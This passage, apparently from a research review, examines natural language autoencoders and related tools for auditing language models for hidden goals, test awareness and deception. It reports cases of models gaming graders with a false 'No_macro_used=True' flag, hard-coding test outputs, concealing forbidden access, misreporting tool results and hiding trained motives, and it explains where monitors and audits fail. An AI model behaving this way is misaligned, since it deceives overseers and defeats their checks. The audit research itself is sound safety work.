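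So the activation held information about the cause that the explanation left out. The test covers only one position, and explanations from other positions may mention the hint. Sood concludes that natural language autoencoders can verbalize an influence but don't show whether it changed the outcome.

### Rewarding more of the information

Lek and colleagues propose a different reward, which they call Flow-NLA. Instead of rebuilding the activation from the text alone, the reconstructor receives the text and a noisy version of the activation:

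*x* = *a* *h* + *b* *ε*, with *a*² + *b*² = 1

Here *ε* is random noise, and *a* and *b* set how much of the activation remains. The reconstructor has to remove the noise, and the verbalizer gets a higher reward when its text makes this easier. The reward combines the reconstructor's errors over a wide range of noise levels.

In the example with four directions, suppose the true activation is (1, 0), the ratio *b*/*a* is 0.6, and the noisy version, divided by *a*, is (0.55, 0.5). Right and up are then about equally likely. The best estimate without any text is roughly (0.48, 0.41), which has a squared error of 0.44. The word "horizontal" rules out up and down and moves the estimate to about (0.91, 0), with an error of about 0.01. It therefore receives a substantial reward, although it received none under the old reward.

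The table compares the two rewards on the same target models.

| Target model | False claims, standard reward | False claims, Flow-NLA | Writing defects per explanation, standard reward | Writing defects per explanation, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84% | 72% | 1.63 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 78% | 61% | 1.38 | 0.89 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 81% | 73% | 1.50 | 0.75 |

The explanations stayed about as useful for classifying the text, changing by less than one percentage point. They became slightly worse for predicting the behaviour of two of the models and slightly better for the third. Lek and colleagues caution that the training runs also differed in other ways, which limits how much of the improvement they can credit to the new reward.

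This is an improvement, but most claims are still false. Flow-NLA rewards correct information that previously went unrewarded, but it still gives a high reward to false phrases that make the activation easier to predict. It is also vulnerable to Denamganaï's swap, because a reconstructor that undoes the swap removes the noise exactly as before. Unlike the factuality reward that Bazzani and Mossing added, neither version checks claims against the source text.

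### Checks from outside the pair

A reconstructor that never trained with the verbalizer is a useful test for private codes, and the story experiments show that this test can work. It cannot test whether an explanation is true, because a false name that points to the right subject would help any competent reconstructor. An independent reconstructor may also share assumptions with the original reconstructor if both learned from summaries by the same model.

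To check the explanatory part of the text, Šekrst and Geld suggest that the auditor change it, run both versions through the reconstructor and take the difference between the two reconstructions. If they don't differ, the score doesn't support the claim, and the auditor should mark it as unverified. If they do, the auditor can steer the target model with the difference and see whether its behaviour changes as the claim predicts. Šekrst and Geld also suggest reporting the identifying and explanatory parts separately, so that nobody takes support for one as support for the other.

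The check takes little work, and a claim can fail it. It works best when a clear prediction follows from the claim, as it does from a claim about a rhyme. Less follows from the claim that the model suspects a test, because many different states could produce the same cautious behaviour. Šekrst and Geld also note that independent evidence is scarcest for hidden goals and strategic deception. Researchers who audit a model in use don't already know its goal, as they would if they had planted it themselves.

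### Training the target model to stay readable

Dingeto leaves the verbalizer alone and changes the target model. The method, RECAP, adds small linear predictors to the target model during its own training. They have to read chosen content, such as whether certain words occurred in the recent text, directly from an activation:

loss = language-modelling loss + *w* × predictors' loss

The number *w* sets the weight of the second term, which pushes the model to store the chosen content where a linear probe can read it. A related method, training the target model to make its activations resemble their own reconstructions, instead erased content that probes could read before.

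With RECAP, new verbalizers in the story experiments stated the chosen content correctly nearly every time, and no private codes appeared in any of the five runs. On Pythia-160M, a small real language model, fresh probes detected the 64 chosen words with an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99, and any loss in the model's language performance was too small to distinguish from zero. But only 44% to 46% of the words a new verbalizer stated were correct. That is far better than the 6% for an ordinary copy of the model, but still too low for an auditor to rely on the text.

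The probe is therefore the better tool, and it can check what the verbalizer writes. Dingeto tested this against an adversary that replaces a true word in an explanation with the false word that keeps the reconstruction score highest. A random false word lowered the score by 0.173, but the adversary's choice lowered it by only 0.022, which someone watching the score would barely notice. The probe on the RECAP model still separated true words from false ones with an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.51 for a probe on the ordinary model.

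The protection covers only the content that the developers chose. For words outside their list, the probe did no better on the RECAP model than on the ordinary model. Most of the benefit also disappeared within 250 steps when Dingeto continued training without the predictors. Larger lists reduced language performance more, with a clear loss at 512 words.

For the method to help in an audit, developers would have to decide in advance what should stay readable and have correct labels for it during training. That is feasible for words in a text, but much harder for a goal that nobody suspects. The method also cannot show that the model uses what it stores. When Dingeto transplanted the relevant activations in the RECAP model, the model's behaviour barely changed, so a probe could confirm that the chosen content was present even though it had almost no effect on what the model did.

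## What an auditor can infer from an intermediary's report

No single check makes an intermediary's report certain, so an auditor has to decide how much the report should change their opinion of the target model. They can calculate this with Bayes' rule if they know how often the intermediary produces such a report for models that have the property in question and how often for models that lack it.

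### A report of a hidden goal

In this invented case, one model in 100 has a hidden goal. The tool reports a hidden goal for 80% of the models that have one (its detection rate) and for 5% of the models that don't (its false-alarm rate). Out of 10,000 models, 100 have a hidden goal, and the tool flags 80 of them. It also flags 495 of the other 9,900. The probability that a flagged model has a hidden goal is therefore

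80 / (80 + 495) ≈ 0.14

The report has raised the probability from 1% to 14%. That may justify a closer look, but the report is still far more likely to be a false alarm than a correct one.

The calculation is easier to extend in terms of odds, the probability that the model has a hidden goal divided by the probability that it doesn't:

odds after the report = odds before × (detection rate / false-alarm rate)

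The ratio 0.80/0.05 = 16 measures the strength of the evidence, so the odds here go from 1/99 to 16/99, or about 0.16. The auditor can multiply by 16 again after a second report if it is independent, meaning that its chances are still 80% and 5% whatever the first result was. This brings the odds to about 2.6 and the probability to about 72%.

### Reports that share a cause

Running the same verbalizer again on the same activation rarely gives an independent report, because whatever triggered a false alarm the first time, such as a spy story in the prompt, is still there. If false alarms recur in 80% of repeat runs, as often as correct reports do, a second matching report multiplies the odds by 0.80/0.80 = 1 and the probability stays at 14%. If false alarms recur in only half of repeat runs, the probability rises to about 21%.

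Many explanations can provide very little evidence if they all describe the same vector. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used 20 neutral prompts, subtracting an original model's activation from that of a fine-tuned copy and giving the difference to a verbalizer. Later text does not affect an activation, so at positions before the user's message the difference was the same for all 20 prompts. An auditor who collected four explanations per prompt at such a position would have 80 explanations of one vector.

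Repetition across tokens has the same weakness, because both a verbalizer's true claims and its habits recur. When Blasi Núñez and colleagues examined three models fine-tuned on harmful advice, nearly all the explanations labelled the text's genre and format, for example as a blog-style article, but only some mentioned the subject of the fine-tuning. The AI agent reading the explanations took the recurring labels for the main signal and rarely mentioned the models' misbehaviour in its conclusions. A better measure is how much more often a claim recurs for the audited model than for comparable models.

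### How each kind of error changes the result

The intermediary's prior raises the false-alarm rate for themes the intermediary tends to mention. If that rate rises from 5% to 20% in the invented case, the ratio falls from 16 to 4, and the probability after a report is only about 4%, as in the earlier oracle example.

This effect can vary greatly between claims. Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested the verbalizer for Qwen2.5-7B on 20 Taboo models, each trained to hide a secret word. The verbalizer mentioned "book" in 40% of its readings of models hiding a different word. Even if it always mentioned "book" for the model that was hiding it, the ratio of the correct-mention rate to the false-mention rate would be only 1/0.40 = 2.5. Most of the other words rarely came up for the wrong model. After further training on activation differences, the verbalizer named the right word 35.8% of the time for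 seven models it had not trained on, while most wrong words came up less than 2% of the time, for a ratio of about 18 or more. An auditor therefore needs a false-alarm rate for the particular claim, since an average for the whole tool would hide the problem with "book".

Hallucination can make the details of a report wrong even when its main claim is correct. Suppose the report in the invented case also describes the goal as promoting the developer's products, and such details are right in 30% of correct reports. The probability that the model has this goal is then 0.14 × 0.30, or about 4%. The added detail makes the claim less likely to be true, even though it may make the report sound more convincing.

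Šekrst and Geld propose treating the error rate for checkable claims as a lower bound on the error rate for claims that nobody can check. The two rates may differ, so this is a cautious working rule, not an estimate. Training a verbalizer to make fewer false claims can also make its explanations vague and hedged. This eventually happened when Bazzani and Mossing rewarded true claims throughout training, so they limited the reward to a short final phase.

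### When the tool reports nothing

In the invented case, the tool reports nothing for 20 of the 100 models with a hidden goal and for 9,405 of the 9,900 without one. So when the tool reports nothing, the probability that the model has a hidden goal falls from 1% to 20/9,425, or about 0.2%.

If a blind spot cuts the detection rate to 5%, the same as the false-alarm rate, the tool reports nothing for 95 models with a hidden goal and the same 9,405 without one. The probability that a model with no report has a hidden goal then stays at 1%. An auditor who still assumed 80% detection would underestimate the risk by a factor of about five. Šekrst and Geld warn that a regulator who believes these tools reveal a model's true thoughts may clear a model because the tool gave no incriminating explanation.

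The detection rate depends partly on which layer the auditor examines. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a model trained to exploit known errors in reward models, the systems that score answers during training. An autoencoder trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint produced explanations that mentioned reward models, but one trained on a layer two thirds of the way through did not. Bazzani and Mossing found that for six Taboo models, the secret word appeared more reliably in explanations of earlier layers than in explanations of the layer they had trained the autoencoder on.

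What an auditor can infer also depends on which tokens are sampled. In the blackmail test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tool detected suspicion of a test less often than Claude Opus 4.6 openly wrote about it. They had sampled 50 tokens from responses thousands of tokens long. If the relevant passage takes up 1% of a response, 50 random tokens miss it with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. Denser sampling would not solve the whole problem, because even the explanations for tokens next to the written suspicion did not mention it.

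Averaging activations over many tokens and explaining the average is a way to cover a long transcript with less compute. Bazzani and Mossing found that averaging made secret words harder to recover, because they showed up mainly at the start of the model's reply. But it helped with fabricated information that ran through a longer passage, until the average covered more tokens than the passage contained.

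Short explanations may also leave out one concept because another takes up the space. In the Taboo models, explanations mostly named the secret word at different positions from those where they mentioned secrecy or hints. Blasi Núñez and colleagues suggest that the stronger concept crowds out the other. An explanation that correctly names a word could therefore omit that the model is hiding it.

Finally, an auditor may have a verbalizer made for the original model but not for the fine-tuned copy under audit. For Llama 3.3 70B, this mismatch lowered the fraction of variance explained by 0.06 to 0.10 on neutral prompts, and by 0.24 to 0.39 on prompts that asked for the secret word, which were the most relevant to the hidden behaviour. The smaller Qwen and Gemma models showed little or no loss, and even the reduced Llama scores were comparable to those for the original Qwen model.

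### Which control changes which number

An auditor can estimate some of these quantities with control runs.

| Control | What it helps estimate | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Run the tool on the model before fine-tuning, or on similar models without the property | The false-alarm rate | False alarms triggered by harmless effects of the fine-tuning |
| Run it on a randomly initialised model | How much of the output requires nothing that the target learned | Habits that appear only with realistic activations |
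| Give the intermediary the text alone | How much the report adds to the transcript | Whether the target used information that the text also contains |
| Use a different intermediary | Whether a second report counts as independent | Errors that both intermediaries share |
| Change the target's internal state | Whether the state affects behaviour as the report claims | Other states that would have the same effect |

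Estimating a false-alarm rate precisely takes many control runs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used 50 ordinary coding transcripts as one control, and their tool reported signs of test awareness in two of them (4%), both conversations about designing tests. Two alarms in 50 runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. If an auditor knew the false-alarm rate in the invented case only that precisely, the probability after a report could be anywhere from 6% to 62%.

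A randomly initialised target is most useful as a control for feature labels, which can score well even on random networks. It is a less convincing control for a verbalizer, because random activations may look nothing like those the verbalizer was trained on. A verbalizer that never mentions a hidden goal when given random activations could still mention one too often when given activations from real models.

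The text-only control tests whether the transcript alone would have led to the same report. If it would have, the ratio is 1 for an auditor who has already read the transcript. Li and colleagues found that a text-only baseline matched a trained verbalizer on average, but the comparison depends on which model reads the text. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to identify a blogger's age group, a book's historical period and a writer's native language. With almost every wording of the question, it was more accurate when it read the autoencoder's explanations than when it read the documents. Claude Opus 4.8 was much better than Qwen at identifying them from the documents. To find out whether a tool adds anything, an auditor should therefore give the transcript to the strongest reader available.

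An auditor can also keep the text the same and change the target, as Torrielli and colleagues did with Taboo models that hid different words.

Changing the intermediary justifies multiplying by 16 again only if the two tools make unrelated mistakes. Two verbalizers that were trained on summaries by the same language model may share a prior. Denamganaï describes a finding by Anurin that another model's reconstructor can still use one model's explanations, with a loss equivalent to undoing 20% to 60% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Much of the information is therefore not in a private code, but two models that use words in the same way can also make the same mistakes. A linear probe or a search of the training data would probably provide more independent evidence than another verbalizer.

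An auditor can get new evidence by intervening on the target. Suppose a report includes a prediction of how the model's behaviour will change when the auditor alters a certain state, and the prediction comes true for 70% of models with the hidden goal and 10% of those without it. A successful test then raises the probability that the model has the hidden goal from 14% to about 53%. Šekrst and Geld recommend that in an audit, a claim about what a state does should pass a test of this kind before it enters the record. For exploratory work, they accept a published error rate and a clear separation between tested and untested claims instead.

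Interventions can produce false alarms too. In *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent investigated models with planted behaviours. Steering the models towards honesty often made them admit to misalignment they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads. It identified the planted behaviour in 22.3% of runs with steering and 35.5% without it. An auditor should therefore apply the same intervention to a control model before treating a confession as evidence.

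### How people respond to wrong explanations

These calculations help only if the auditor gives a report the weight it deserves, and an auditor may give a fluent explanation too much. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) describes the larger of two recent experiments, a preregistered study in which 308 people answered difficult factual questions with the help of prepared responses from a fictional language model. Each participant saw right and wrong answers, with and without explanations, and with and without links to sources.

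Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. They also made people more confident and less likely to ask follow-up questions, which would be a particular problem in an audit. Links to sources reduced reliance on wrong answers. Contradictions within an explanation also reduced it, even compared with giving no explanation. If an AI agent condenses a verbalizer's contradictory output into a tidy summary, it may remove a warning sign that a human reader would have noticed.

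In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high school graduates to judge answers by the language model DeepSeek R1 to hard science and mathematics problems, which the participants could not easily check. They assigned 25 people to each of five conditions and paid a bonus for correct judgments. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong. The table gives the share of answers that participants accepted, calculated from the published accuracy figures. The last column divides the first share by the second, as in the ratio for the tool above.

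| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 1.1 |
| The model's full written reasoning | 76% | 55% | 1.4 |
| A summary of that reasoning | 65% | 52% | 1.2 |
| An argument that the answer is right | 75% | 58% | 1.3 |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 1.4 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that written reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, but their figures support a weaker conclusion. One-sided arguments raised acceptance of right answers by 14 percentage points and of wrong answers by 5, so participants' judgments became slightly more accurate. The 5-point increase could easily be due to chance, because each condition had only about 100 judgments of wrong answers. The 11-point advantage of two-sided arguments over one-sided ones is more promising but still uncertain.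 In every condition, a participant's acceptance of an answer was little evidence that it was right.

People may also fail to notice when an explanation is unfaithful. Palod and colleagues cite a study by Sharma and colleagues in which users who saw one explanation at a time found responses with unfaithful explanations as trustworthy as those with genuine ones.

Neither experiment tested professional auditors or explanations of a model's internals, so the results may not apply to either. Auditors can learn a tool's error rates and run controls, which should make them harder to mislead, but they have no answer key for a hidden goal. The closest evidence on readers of interpretability output is the BERT study described earlier, in which two annotators found patterns in about as many sets of sentences for random directions as for real neurons. Human teams have also played auditing games, in which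 they search a model for a planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues describe these games as tests of whether a team finds the behaviour, so the games do not isolate how a false explanation affects the team's judgment.

AI agents that read such output can also fail to make full use of a correct report. One model in *AuditBench* cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced only the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder identified a directly relevant feature, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding and did not test for the cheating. An auditor has to think of a hypothesis before using Bayes' rule to raise its probability.

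## What audits using these tools have found and missed

Anthropic's pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview are among the few public cases of these tools helping to explain behaviour that nobody planted. The researchers read explanations from natural language autoencoders for ideas about why a model had behaved oddly, then looked for other evidence.

### Replies in the wrong language

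Early versions of Opus 4.6 answered some English prompts in Spanish, Arabic, Chinese or Korean, as well as in Russian, as described earlier. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took one transcript for each of the five languages and counted how often the explanations mentioned each language. The explanations repeatedly mentioned the language of the eventual reply, long before the model began writing it, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. A verbalizer that tended to mention foreign languages in general would not have produced this pattern.

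The word "vodka" in the Russian transcript does not seem to explain the model's reply. The explanations mentioned Russian before that word appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". According to the explanations, the model took the user for someone whose first language was really Russian. Nothing obvious in the prompt supported that, so the researchers suspected the training data, where they found the half-translated examples described in the opening section.

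These examples are good evidence about the cause because they exist regardless of what the verbalizer wrote, though retraining the model without them would be a more direct test. Whether the model believed anything about the user is still open to interpretation. The faulty examples could have taught it to prepare a Russian reply whenever a user's English sounded translated, and a verbalizer might describe that preparation as a suspicion about the user's native language.

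### A tool result that the model ignored

In another test, a user gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and asked it to use a code tool. The testers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy, although its instructions were to report results accurately.

The explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 while reading the problem and later relied on that stored answer. The researchers checked this with attribution graphs, which are circuit graphs built from sparse autoencoder features. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the problem, and it outweighed a feature for the 92 in the tool's result. The graphs also depend on an intermediary, the autoencoder, but its errors have little in common with a verbalizer's fabrications, so the agreement between the two methods is strong evidence.

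The explanations also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy at that point and had not planned to deceive the user. The graphs don't test this conclusion, which depends on the absence of references to deception at earlier tokens. That absence is weak evidence because nobody knows how often the verbalizer would detect a plan to deceive.

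### Reasoning about a grader

During training, Mythos Preview received a task with the instruction not to use macros. It used one anyway, and set a variable in its script to "No_macro_used=True". The explanations described the model as thinking about a grader and treating the variable as a way to mislead it. The script proves that the model broke the rule and made a false statement about it, but only the explanations indicate that it was thinking about a grader.

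Bazzani and Mossing recount a similar case in which an early version of Mythos Preview devised a way to gain extra access rights and then removed the evidence. The account of its motive again comes from the verbalizer, whose explanations described the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection, but an auditor would probably have suspected that from the deletion alone.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also studied a simpler case with Opus 4.6. A user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always chose an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without the formula, it always chose an odd one. The researchers then steered the model with the edit described earlier, which changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the explanation of a single token. This produced more odd numbers than steering with a random vector did.

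The experiment shows that information at that token can affect the choice. Šekrst and Geld point out that the steering vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may react as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalized. On that reading, the result does not show that the model held a belief about its reward before the researchers intervened. The behaviour also changed with small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

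### Guessing the cause without the tool

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested whether an auditor needs the explanations to think of the right cause. They described four behaviours from the work of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, without the causes, to two older Claude models whose training data predated that work. The models listed the five causes they considered most likely, ten times each. The last two columns show how often the right cause was among the first three guesses.

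| Behaviour | Cause found with the explanations | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply in a foreign language | Untranslated replies in the training data | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Misreported tool result | An answer worked out in advance | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Rhyming couplet | A rhyme chosen before the line began | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Repeating a wrong answer after calculating the right one | A wrong answer memorised in training | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

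The researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier. The repeated mentions of Russian also favoured one explanation over others, whereas a guess provides no evidence that the cause is correct. Still, the result weakens the case for using these tools mainly to generate hypotheses, because if a language model can list the likely causes, an auditor mostly needs help choosing between them.

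### Measuring unspoken awareness of a test

Auditors already know to ask whether a model suspects it is being tested, so they need a way to measure this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and generated an explanation for each token. A language model graded the explanations, and the researchers counted a transcript as aware if it had even one sign of test awareness. Two of the researchers also graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them.

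This rule magnifies small error rates. If a share *q* of explanations show a false sign of awareness, and these errors are independent, the share of transcripts wrongly counted as aware is

1 − (1 − *q*)⁵⁰

This is about 5% when *q* is 0.1% and about 39% when *q* is 1%, so 97% agreement is not enough to show that the measure is reliable. The results on real use are more reassuring. The coding control had two flagged transcripts out of 50, a noise floor of about 4%, and Anthropic reports a rate below 1% for ordinary conversations on claude.ai.

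The measure exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never wrote that it suspected it was being tested. The measure was 16% in a test of whether the model would take destructive actions while coding, and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems.

The comparison between tests and real use was the first of three checks, all of which largely matched predictions. For the second, the researchers steered the model along a direction associated with being tested. On all six evaluations they tried, steering towards it raised the measure and steering away lowered it. For the third, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic. A multiple-choice chemistry question, for example, became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. The measure fell or stayed the same on all 11, although several of the differences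 were small enough to be noise.

Šekrst and Geld object that a state tracking whether prompts look artificial would respond in the same way. This objection applies directly to the rewritten prompts, because they look less like an exam. The steering check has a further weakness because the researchers added the test-related direction at every layer, including the one the verbalizer reads. The verbalizer could therefore mention tests more often just because it detected the added direction.

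Some of the phrases counted as awareness also fit the objection, such as "Consistent with swebench task format" for SWE-bench. A model can recognise a benchmark's format without suspecting that anyone is testing it. A phrase from the blackmail scenario, "this is a safety evaluation context", is closer to what auditors worry about.

A simpler method would be to ask the model afterwards whether the transcript came from a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer the verbalizer's explanations because a model might put the clues together only when asked, and a deceptive model might lie. They speculate that a verbalizer has less opportunity to draw new conclusions because it sees only one activation.

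They treat the measure as relative, so a score of 20% does not mean that the model believes it is being tested 20% of the time. The measure can still help a designer choose the more realistic of two versions of a test. The objection matters less for this purpose, because a prompt that looks artificial to the model is a problem even if the model has not concluded that it is a test.

### A contest with a planted motive

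Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the tools on a model with a known secret, using an auditing game designed by Marks and colleagues. The target was the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 from the opening section, which had been trained on fake documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 supposed preferences of reward models, such as for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the target to act on 47 of these preferences and hide that it was doing so. The auditor, an AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, won if its report established that the target knew its odd behaviours exploited errors in reward models.

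Without access to the training data, agents with a natural language autoencoder won 12% to 15% of the time, while agents without one won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed that it included chocolate, and found explanations that described the chocolate as a known reward-model bias. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They revealed individual quirks, for instance through a feature for chocolate in recipes, but no feature for reward-model bias.

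In an earlier version of the game by Bricken and colleagues, agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder, but only if the autoencoder's training data included the fake documents. A sparse autoencoder mainly learns features for concepts common in its training data. With the fake documents included, it can learn a feature for reward-model bias, which the agent can use to find the incriminating text. The agent is then partly using the autoencoder to search the autoencoder's own training data. In a real audit, nobody would know which documents to include.

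The comparison may not have been fair, even though Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained both tools on generic text. As the opening section explained, the verbalizer's copied weights already contained information about the fake documents, and the sparse autoencoder had no such source.

The activation probably contributed too. If the weights alone had supplied the idea of reward-model bias, it should also have appeared in the explanations of the later layer, whose verbalizers were presumably copies of the target too. A verbalizer copied from the ordinary Haiku 3.5 would be a better test, and it looks feasible because the researchers report that these autoencoders seem to transfer well between fine-tuned versions of a model. An auditor who only wants to discover the motive may not mind whether the information came from the activation or the weights, since both came from the target.

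The tool was not always useful, even in this game. Agents that could search only the pretraining data, which contained the fake documents, found them almost immediately, and the explanations were nearly a distraction. Agents that could search all the training data did worse because they assumed the problem came from later training and searched there first. The explanations did help these agents.

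The target had a hidden motive in every run, so the results give a detection rate but no false-alarm rate. With a detection rate of 15%, a failed search is weak evidence that a model has no hidden motive. If one model in 100 has such a motive, finding nothing lowers the probability that the audited model has one from 1% to 0.85% at best.

### Agents and 56 planted behaviours

Results from a single target may not apply to others. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues gave each of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as opposition to AI regulation or a secret political loyalty. Half learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. All were then trained not to confess. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 could chat with the target and use one additional tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and succeeded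 if any was right.

| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the target continue plain text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Having the target write the user's next message, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Starting the target's reply for it, with text from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

None of the three best tools examines the target's internals. They work well because the helper model writes many varied prompts at once. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

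Tools that read or change the target's internals helped mainly with the easiest targets, which had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confessing. On these targets, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On harder targets, they often made no difference or made results worse. Activation oracles were among the better tools, and sparse autoencoders added little. The benchmark did not include natural language autoencoders.

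Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce useful evidence without helping the agent, which they call a tool-to-agent gap. Some agents hardly used the tool, some could not separate the evidence from the noise, and others saw the right evidence but did not turn it into a hypothesis. Testing only a tool's output can therefore overstate how much it helps in an audit.

### Behaviours that nobody planted

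Planted behaviours may also be unusually easy for these tools to detect. Narrow fine-tuning can leave content in a model's activations that is unrelated to the prompt, such as the secret word in a Taboo model. An agent can then succeed by looking for whatever seems out of place.

Karvonen and colleagues therefore studied behaviours that arose without such training, mostly in response to real users' prompts. In their system, CHIVE, an AI agent finds an unexpected behaviour and then edits the prompt to discover what causes it. In one case, Gemma 3 27B wrote that the function call randomNum(10, 2) returned values from 2 to 9, when the correct range was 2 to 11. It made this error in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", so the original names had evidently caused the error.

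The researchers then turned such experiments into a test of the tools. A language model received a transcript and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. It could make up to five calls to one tool. An edit counted as changing the behaviour if it shifted the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if the shift was at most 15 points. The table shows the AUC on 1,294 cases for Gemma.

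| Predicting model | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With natural language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool gave better results than the transcript, and Gemini did clearly worse with two of them. The results were similar for Qwen3-8B, and more tool calls did not help.

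Karvonen and colleagues looked for the reason in the autoencoder's explanations. These usually mentioned both the part of the prompt in question and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. For 479 edits that changed the behaviour, the explanations stated the causal link in only three cases. Weaker hints of a link were more common, but they added almost nothing to what the transcript already showed.

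In one case, a plausible explanation misled the predicting model. A user asked Gemma what goals streamers set on the video site Twitch, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The explanations at that point described a list of famous streamers, and xqc is famous. The predicting model concluded that Gemma had picked a celebrity and that changing the default would have no effect, but Gemma stopped looking up xqc when the default was changed.

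In another example, Gemma recommended MiniLM, which cannot write text, for building a chatbot. The researchers added a reminder that the chatbot had to answer in natural language. The predicting model correctly lowered its estimate that the reminder would matter from 50% to 25%, but it did so because the explanations didn't mention which models can write text. The tools generally pushed predictions towards "no effect". With the natural language autoencoder, Opus 4.8's accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on edits that had no effect and fell from 73% to 63% on edits that had one.

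The test covers only causes that editing the prompt can reveal. A motive learned in training, like the one in the auditing game, may leave clearer traces in the activations. The predicting model was also not allowed to steer the target, because that would have come close to running the experiment. The result therefore concerns what an auditor can learn by reading these outputs, and is not evidence against using them to design interventions.

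### Training a verbalizer for audits

Bazzani and Mossing tried to make natural language autoencoders for Qwen3-8B more useful to auditors. They gave the verbalizer activations from 28 layers instead of one, along with a summary of activations from earlier tokens, then added a short final training phase that rewarded true claims. The new version did better on most tests. For example, the summary of earlier tokens made the explanations better at revealing when a book was written.

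Neither the new design nor training beyond the first 100 steps improved results on one test that is especially relevant to audits. The researchers showed Qwen a series of 30 questions with the correct option marked, followed by one with a wrong option marked. They then asked a judge to decide from the explanation whether the misleading mark had caused a wrong answer. Bazzani and Mossing, citing the CHIVE result, suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise. That cannot fully explain the failure in every model, because in the similar test by Denamganaï described earlier, linear probes found information about a hint's influence that the explanations left out.

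Longer training made the explanations worse at revealing a book's period and at naming a technique that Qwen could have used to solve a mathematics problem without writing out the steps. They kept getting better at revealing secret words for most of training, so no single stopping point was best for every task.

After 500 steps of ordinary training, the researchers rewarded the verbalizer for true claims for 50 steps. Claude Opus 4.8 scored each explanation from 1 to 9 by comparing it with the text and with several likely continuations. This substantially raised the accuracy of checkable claims, and the only clear drawback was that the verbalizer became less sensitive to concepts the researchers had injected into the activations. Under the judge's instructions, claims about the model's inner state neither raised nor lowered the score. The method therefore does not directly train the verbalizer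 to describe motives or suspicions accurately, and these are what an auditor most wants to know about.

A verbalizer rewarded for true claims throughout training became vague. For an announcement from a Korean language programme that offered Cornell gift cards, the ordinary verbalizer wrongly named Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The one rewarded for true claims wrote "likely university setting", which was correct but would tell an auditor very little.

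The tools did better at detecting invented results. The researchers gave Qwen clerical tasks that it could not complete, and kept the cases where it made up the missing information without admitting it. The tools' explanations of these cases sometimes referred to the fabrication, in phrases such as "mock license records". In transcripts without fabrication, about 1% of explanations gave a false alarm, a figure that auditors seldom have. The detection rate varied widely between training runs.

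### Present use at Anthropic

Anthropic's researchers have continued to use natural language autoencoders in audits. Bazzani and Mossing report that during the training of Claude Opus 4.8, the autoencoders' explanations showed that in some cases the model appeared to reason about a grader, although neither the prompt nor its output mentioned grading.

Lindsey gives two reasons why such tools are becoming more important. The first is the decline in written reasoning described in the opening section. OpenAI has likewise reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The second reason is that Anthropic has more incidents to investigate, including cyber exploits against real people and systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. These investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

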